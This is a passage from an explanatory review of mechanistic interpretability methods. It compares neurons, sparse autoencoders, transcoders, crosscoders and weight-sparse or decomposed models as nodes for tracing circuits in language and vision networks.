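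This is a serious challenge to superposition as an account of InceptionV1. It doesn't settle whether superposition occurs in language models, which have to represent far more than a thousand categories of photograph. Single neurons also aren't the best nodes in every vision network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components, which are directions spread over many neurons, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could still be right about newer networks, since AlexNet lacks the later improvements. But if so, whether neurons are good nodes depends on the architecture, and researchers have to check it for each kind of model.

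### Tracing a circuit neuron by neuron

A list of important neurons isn't yet a circuit, because it has no edges. Arora and colleagues calculated those with the same simplified model they had used to rank the neurons. The edge from one neuron to another is the earlier activation multiplied by the derivative of the later activation with respect to it. For two neurons at the same position, if the later one has gate sum *g*, up sum *u* and frozen factor *s*, and the earlier one has activation *a*, the direct edge works out to

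½*as*[*u*(*w*_gate·*w*_out) + *g*(*w*_up·*w*_out)]

apart from the divisor in the normalization. The two dot products are the virtual weights, and they never change. But *u* and *g* depend on the text, so the same two neurons, unlike two curve detectors, can have a positive edge on one input and a negative one on another. Neuron-level tracing gives an exact account of one text at a time, and a researcher who wants a general account has to compare many such graphs.

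Arora and colleagues rescaled each edge to show how much of the final result passes along it. An edge measures the earlier neuron's total effect on the later one if derivatives may pass through other MLP neurons in the layers between them. Otherwise, it measures only the direct effect, which attention heads may still carry to another position. Graphs with direct edges were more faithful, presumably because an effect through a third neuron already appears as two separate edges.

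Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons for the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness above 80%, an average of a hundred edges per neuron for a choice as simple as "is" or "are". Nobody can take in that many edges at a glance, the way they can see the arc of weights in the curve circuit. Although the neurons are sparse, the connections between them are still too dense to read.

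Arora and colleagues selected a small set of neurons to get a graph that people could follow. They asked the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers left out 12 neurons that were active in every task, then kept the 257 others responsible for at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. From these they picked by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, neurons that promote the names of capitals, and neurons that promote "Austin".

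They then multiplied the activations in each group by some factor between −4 and 4. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fitted their labels, while rescaling the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling just one neuron from the group that promotes capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

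The interventions are good evidence that these neurons do what their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is readable. The 23 neurons make up 9% of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions made sense. The diagram does not account for the other 234, which passed the same threshold. The six groups also match those that Anthropic researchers had already found with learned features in a different model. That agreement between two models and two kinds of node is striking, but Arora and colleagues knew from the earlier work what to look for.

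The evidence from the agreement circuit is less selective, because Arora and colleagues published the descriptions of its leading neurons without filtering them. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", they found that groups of neurons had distinct, intelligible roles. At "secretaries" and the next word, middle-layer neurons mostly recorded whether the noun was singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, neurons in the last few layers dealt with the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages.

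Many of the individual descriptions are much less helpful. One of the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" responds, according to its description, to production processes in industry when its activation is positive. The description of its negative side lists French words such as "pourrait" and "va", which are singular verb forms, so considering both signs makes it at least plausible that the neuron plays a part in agreement. Another neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positively on plural forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues worked this out from the passages that activate it most strongly, and the automatic descriptions only suggest this pattern.

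They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better descriptions and principled ways of grouping neurons that work together. Grouping would give up some of the appeal of using neurons as nodes, because researchers have to define a group themselves, unlike a neuron. Several neurons stand for "Texas", which also suggests that the natural unit may be a pattern across neurons, even if each neuron has a clear meaning by itself.

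## Using learned features as nodes

If researchers used directions across many neurons as nodes, as the 2020 definition of a feature allowed, it would matter less that some neurons have several meanings and others share one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on the grounds that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. If a layer holds its features in superposition, researchers have to extract the features before they can draw edges between them.

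### Five features in two dimensions

The first clear demonstration of superposition used a very small network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a model to squeeze a list of feature values *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*

*y* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction the model gives to one feature. In the best-known example there are five features of decreasing importance, and *h* has two dimensions. The result depends on sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero:

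- When the features are always present, the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs that point in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity matters because features that are on together can interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions have length one and are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, its two neighbours in the pentagon receive 0.31 and the other two receive −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the positive interference and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 is left. But if features 1 and 3 are both on, each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 twice and stays positive after the bias. The model then loses both features that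 were present and produces one that was absent. If such pairs are rare, these errors are a small drawback compared with the benefit of representing three extra features.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It calls superposition partial when the model represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, and full when it drops none.

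A circuit has to compute with features as well as store them, and Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can also calculate the absolute values of features in superposition. They suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. A feature would then be something that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", since they had chosen to make the features sparse and to give the model fewer dimensions than features.

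### Learning a dictionary

*Towards monosemanticity* applied the idea to its one-layer language model. One of the model's 512 neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The researchers had first tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one or a few neurons could be active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings. A simple case shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and there are four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict the token exactly in that situation but must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron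 with two meanings even without superposition, so a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence of superposition.

They then left the language model as it was and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Given the vector *x* of the layer's 512 activations, the autoencoder computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The list *f* holds the activations of the learned features, and each column of the decoder matrix *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. The vector *x̂* is the attempted copy of *x*. Training minimizes

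‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second penalizes the total activation, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of *W*_dec must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

Researchers call the set of learned directions a dictionary. The dictionaries in *Towards monosemanticity* ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers trained them on 8 billion activation vectors and periodically reset features that had stopped firing. They chose an autoencoder over more exact methods partly because an exact method might find features that the language model itself cannot use. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities.

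Later versions often replace the penalty with a stricter rule. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. In all these versions, training does not depend on what the language model later does with a feature. Researchers can therefore use a feature's effects on the model's output as an independent check, but the dictionary may also contain directions that the model never uses.

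### State, addition or computation

A dictionary can describe different things depending on where researchers fit it.

| Input to the dictionary | What it tries to reproduce | What a feature stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a block | The same vector | Something present at that depth, whichever layer added it |
| Output of an MLP layer | The same vector | Something this block adds |
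| Input of an MLP layer | That layer's output | A step from what the layer takes in to what it adds |

The last of these is a transcoder. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, autoencoders are often sufficient for studying the residual stream, but transcoders are essential for MLP layers. The difference between the two matters most for a circuit's edges.

Suppose one autoencoder describes the residual stream before an MLP layer and another describes it after. The usual estimate of an early feature's effect on a later one is *z* · ∂*z*′/∂*z*, where *z* and *z*′ are their activations. The derivative depends on the slopes of thousands of neurons, which change with the text. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one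 input. From that input alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do.

A transcoder replaces the whole layer with a wider, sparser one:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

TC(*x*) = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Its training objective is ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ. This is the autoencoder's objective with a different target, the layer's output in place of its input. Each feature now has an encoder vector *e*, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the stream. If every MLP layer has a transcoder, feature *i* in one layer contributes

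*z*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

to feature *j* in a later layer at the same position, leaving aside layer normalization. This is the virtual weight between two neurons again, with features in their place. The activation *z*ᵢ depends on the text, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which developed transcoders independently, draws the practical conclusion. If an earlier feature is the main cause of a later one on one text, we can expect it to activate the later one on other texts too, unless some other feature inhibits it.

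The fixed weights alone can show what a feature detects, without any input text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix of GPT-2 Small. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings, most of them Slavic.

These advantages did not make the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to show that either kind is easier to interpret. Of these, 6 transcoder features and 16 autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

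Transcoders suit circuit analysis better than autoencoders do. An autoencoder can show that "Texas" is present in the residual stream, and a transcoder also shows which earlier features the MLP layer used to produce it. But the transcoder's fixed weights describe the language model only if the transcoder computes the layer's output in the same way as the original neurons.

### Features that last through many blocks

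In a plain convolutional stack, information from a curve detector can reach a distant layer only through neurons in every layer between them, and each of these neurons is a node with its own weights. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry the information between layers, so a researcher who fits a separate dictionary to each layer will find the same feature repeatedly.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three features to illustrate the problem. Two are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Using a separate dictionary for each layer gives 13 nodes, while an ideal description would have three. Most of the edges between the 13 nodes show only that a feature in one layer causes the same feature in the next.

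Their solution, the crosscoder, has a single list of features for all layers:

*f* = ReLU(Σₗ *W*_encˡ *a*ˡ + *b*_enc)

*â*ˡ = *W*_decˡ *f* + *b*_decˡ

Here *a*ˡ is the activation vector at layer *l*, and *â*ˡ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. A feature has one activation but a separate direction in each layer. It counts as the same feature in every layer because it is active on the same texts, even if its direction changes.

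That freedom proved necessary when Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. A feature's direction was more stable across layers than chance would predict, but it still changed considerably, even between layers where the feature was strong. MLP layers apparently pass on many features with the same meaning but in a new direction, rather than leaving them unchanged in the residual stream. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, though it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. Lindsey and colleagues presented these results as preliminary.

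A crosscoder of this kind is a poor basis for a circuit, because activations in late layers help to determine features in early ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature instead takes input from the stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

*a*ˡ = JumpReLU(*W*_encˡ *x*ˡ)

*ŷ*ˡ = Σₖ *W*_decᵏ⁻ˡ *a*ᵏ, for all layers *k* up to *l*

In these equations, *x*ˡ is the residual stream at layer *l*, *a*ˡ now stands for the feature activations there, and *ŷ*ˡ is the estimate of that MLP layer's output. The matrix *W*_decᵏ⁻ˡ carries features from layer *k* to layer *l*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen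 features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1. It also shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

These shorter paths may leave out real steps. In the same example, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph can't show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean logic model with a known circuit. The transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations and still give the right output.

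The training objective helps explain this. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the sparsity penalty depends on a feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature contributes equally to four layers instead of one, the concatenated vector is only twice as long, because its length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. Extending an active feature to later layers can therefore increase the penalty less than activating new features for the intermediate steps.

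Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute to train, which is why few groups outside Anthropic have used them, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). Their advantages are less clear in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested both kinds of transcoder in a transformer that processes image patches and, like a language model, has a residual stream. The two did about equally well at replacing MLP layers, and both did badly when they replaced every layer for every patch. The main reason the paper gives for choosing the cross-layer kind is that it makes contributions between layers explicit.

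### Ten features or one curve

All these methods assume that a feature is one direction, along which an activation can be larger or smaller. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a case that does not fit this assumption easily. When a text has lines of fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where each line will end, although its input is only a list of tokens. To do this, it has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the line width, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

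Ten features in a crosscoder with 10 million features track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and get wider as the count increases. At one word in the main example, two features were active, one covering counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. The ten features divide up the character count much as the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 divide up orientation.

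The same data also have a geometric description. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold, and the position along it gives the count. The ten feature directions lie close to the curve. Combining the two or three features active at each count reconstructs the curve well, apart from slight kinks.

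A researcher who used only a linear probe might have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line. The probe, which looks for a single direction that predicts the count, accounted for 98.5% of the variation.

Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. They took a line of 42 characters and, at its last two tokens in three early layers, replaced the six-dimensional part of the stream with its average for a different character count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. When they removed these dimensions altogether, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

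Curves also let the model compare the count with the line width, because a matrix can rotate one curve until it lines up with the other. If each quantity lay along a single direction, an attention head's score for the pair would be their product, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two are nearly equal. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose query-key matrix aligns each count with a slightly larger line width, so that the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. One such head on its own would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish them.

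In the last step, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, scoring cases with this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

The two descriptions lead to different circuit graphs. If the nodes are single features, comparing count with width requires a weight for every pair of count and width features. If a node may be a curve in several dimensions, one rotation covers all the pairs. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the first description a "complexity tax". They could avoid it because they had learned from the features which quantity to sort the data by. They had first tried without features and made little progress, because they were looking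 for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Nobody yet has a comparable method for concepts that have no obvious scale, so discrete features remain the usual starting point.

These features may not need a learned dictionary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for similar features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model. Of eight transcoder features that clearly peaked at some position in the line, seven followed the response of a single neuron.

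Curves also pose a problem for training dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) showed that a larger dictionary could in theory use most of its new features to divide a few common curves more finely. It did not settle whether this happens in practice. On some artificial manifolds, extra features soon stopped helping, which would limit how many are wasted this way.

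### Reconstruction error

A dictionary never reproduces activations perfectly. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) compared 844 autoencoders across all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and related their errors to the shape of the activations, including how curved they are. At six layers, it could estimate how much error would remain however large the dictionary was, and this remaining error followed the same geometric ordering. Some of the error may therefore come from approximating curved shapes with a few straight directions.

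The errors add up when a dictionary replaces every layer. Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest cross-layer transcoder for all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, and the two models agreed on the most likely next token in half of the test cases. They made the test hard on purpose by using only predictions that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, the substitute disagrees with the model too often to explain it on its own.

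Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each layer's output back in as an "error node" when they study a prompt. The output is then exact, but nothing explains where the error nodes come from. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. On a scale where 1 means that all the influence of the input on the output passes through features, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for separate transcoders of the same total size.

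Accurate reconstruction is not quite the right goal, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen neurons in an MLP layer and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This changed the model's predicted probabilities less than using a transcoder did, even though the neurons reproduced the layer's output much less accurately. Part of what a transcoder learns must therefore be detail that barely affects the model's behaviour.

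This partly revises Ameisen and colleagues' earlier finding that neurons were clearly worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same until they added the linear map. Transcoders keep some advantage in tracing. In a widely used set of transcoders with 10 to 100 features active per token, more influence still passed through the features than through the neurons.

### Features that change with the dictionary

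If the features were natural parts of the model, dictionaries of different sizes should find the same ones, with larger dictionaries adding some that smaller ones lacked. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some reduced the reconstruction error, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others increased it because they repeated, in a different form, what the smaller dictionary already contained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an estimate that when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

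Many of the other learned features are combinations of several features. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions that the first had learned, and it broke down a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, and an input contains both with a value of 1. Two separate features represent this input with a total activation of 2. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives the same vector with an activation of only √2, about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary would learn the six basic features, while a larger one can reduce its penalty by learning all nine combinations.

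A general feature can also stop firing on cases that a more specific feature covers, an effect called absorption. For example, a punctuation feature might stop firing on question marks once the dictionary has a separate feature for them. If the model treats all punctuation alike, the true circuit has one edge from "punctuation", but the graph would show that edge only for some punctuation marks.

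Leask and colleagues doubt that larger dictionaries will ever converge on one correct list of features. They recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is reasonable for many purposes, but it means the researcher partly chooses what the nodes of a circuit are, which isn't the case when the nodes are heads or neurons.

The features a transcoder learns also depend on its random initial values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in these values. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 appeared in both. With a million each, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. For comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons if we count positive and negative activations separately.

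### Tests that random features pass

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* based its warning about automatic descriptions on a comparison between autoencoders trained on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic descriptions of features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. *Towards monosemanticity* had run a similar check on its one-layer model and found different scores for the trained and random versions. The later paper also found a gap in small models, but it was narrower in large ones.

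One explanation is that text is already sparse, because most words are rare, and random layers preserve much of that structure. A feature that fires on a particular word can then be described easily and accurately, even though it involves no learned computation. The paper supports this explanation with a measure of how wide a range of tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, the range is wider in deeper layers, as we would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, features respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

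Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. They fixed the directions of the features at random values, or kept them close to those values, or fixed the weights that decide when each feature fires. Only the remaining parts could learn. These crippled autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

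| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

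These experiments show that the standard scores are too easy to pass, but not that every learned feature is an artefact. The success of TopK suggests that better training could recover more of the true features. But Korznikov and colleagues knew the right answer only because they had built the data. In a real model, neither a good reconstruction nor a sensible description shows that a feature belongs in a circuit.

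### Neurons in the dictionary

The features least open to these objections are often neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the layers they approximate. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its encoder and its decoder closely matched those of a single neuron. In the later layers of most models, neuron features made up about half of all feature activations but a much smaller share of the dictionary.

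Neuron features also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder. Of the 9,800 features the two smaller transcoders shared, 7,600 were neuron features. The other features captured little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the layer's response, a full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. In the TopK transcoders, many of these other features stayed close to their random starting directions.

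A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the transcoder features that strongly affected addition were the ones that matched these neurons. Removing their contributions cut the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoder features do detect some things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. The feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons, each with several meanings, become active in one layer, and the transcoder combines small groups of neurons into cleaner features for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski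 are not sure that the model itself represents such features.

Their study covers only dense models with up to 27 billion parameters, and it tests small changes to the input, not large interventions. Neuron features are also rare in the first half of most of the models, possibly because early neurons have more meanings than later ones. If so, circuits are most likely to need learned features as nodes in the early layers.

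## Taking the nodes from the weights: sparse training and parameter decomposition

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn their features from activations, so these may not be the features the model's weights compute with. Two lines of research start from the weights instead. One trains a new transformer with so few nonzero weights that people can read them directly. The other splits the weight matrices of an ordinary transformer into simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input.

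### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code and limited the number of non-zero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A later step could make these weights non-zero again, because the gradient covered all the weights. The models started dense, and the team gradually lowered the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

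A neuron in such a model can take input from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model is less likely to spread a concept over many of them. This makes the model's own units plausible nodes. For Gao and colleagues, a node is a single neuron, a coordinate of a query, key or value, or a coordinate of the stream where a layer takes input or adds output. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

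They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model chooses whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node a switch and held switched-off nodes at their average activations. They then used an optimizer to search for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each switch has the same setting for every token and every example, so the circuit describes how the model does the task in general, whereas a graph of transcoder features usually describes one prompt.

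Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Widening a model without adding non-zero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller.

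### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The string opens with one of two tokens, a bracket followed by a double quote or a bracket followed by a single quote. Two neurons in the first MLP layer take input from the token's embedding. One is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. The other is positive for the double quote and negative for the single one.
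2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is positive at the end of the string, so it attends from there to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

The head's query appears to be the same everywhere. When Gao and colleagues held it constant across all their training text, the loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they removed the head's output.

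This circuit is very close to one in a vision network, because both ends of each edge are units of the model and the edge is a single stored number that stays the same for every text. The attention pattern varies from text to text, but one key explains it. The four main parts (two neurons, one query-key pair and one value) have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first.

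Other circuits are less tidy. A model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens and comparing the result with a threshold. The six coordinates involved have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components that this simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Still, the account correctly predicts that the full model will close too few brackets on long lists, because a long list dilutes the average. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

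A weight could also have one role in a task and different roles elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, checked for this by setting single MLP weights to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model wrote short programs to predict those places, and the researchers tested the best one on new text. By their strictest measure, this produced a successful description for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Those two models differ in much besides sparsity, but in a pair with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description.

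The pruning method is less reliable, because it may find circuits that don't reflect how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time, although the full model has no reason to do the task. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In one circuit for the real task, an attention head attended equally to every token, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name.

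With so many nodes to choose from, an optimizer can apparently assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller but, Drori says, perhaps less faithful. The problem may therefore be milder in OpenAI's circuits. It also concerns how researchers extract a circuit from a sparse model, and doesn't show that the weights are any harder to read.

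### The cost, and a bridge to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip much work when zeros are scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way.

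In a separate post, *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside, but he accepts it because the training guarantees sparse connections without interference weights. The paper proposes building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for circuits that recur in larger dense models. It also proposes training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model on one narrow subject, such as deception.

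The second proposal depends on linking a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a pair of maps before every attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two, one in each direction. They also ran hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, and trained the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions matched the dense model's.

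As a test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the coordinate for quote type to the value it has for a single quote, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model has a direction for quote type, but they don't show that it computes or uses that direction through the same nine edges. The dense model also had only four layers.

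### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and looks for a better way to divide up its weights. The toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions shows what the pieces should look like. If *w*ᵢ is the column of its matrix *W* for feature *i*, and *e*ᵢ is a list with a one in place *i* and zeros elsewhere, then

*W* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢᵀ

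Each of the five terms takes one feature as input and adds that feature's direction to the output. When only feature 1 is on, the other four terms give zero, so we can remove any of them without changing the output. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to break up a matrix, can't find these five terms because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix of rank two.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this into a training objective called attribution-based parameter decomposition. The components must add up to the model's weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributed and runs the model with only the *k* components that contributed most. Training then reduces the difference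 between this output and the original model's output. Each component is as large as the whole model, so the method uses a lot of memory.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the pieces smaller. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix and has rank one, so it is the product of an output direction *u*ᵢ and an input direction *v*ᵢ. A second network estimates an importance *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. The method then runs the model with the altered matrix

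*W*′ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

where each *m*ᵢ is a random number between *g*ᵢ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays in full, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalizes both changes in the output and high values of *g*ᵢ, so a subcomponent gets a low importance only if the model can do without it.

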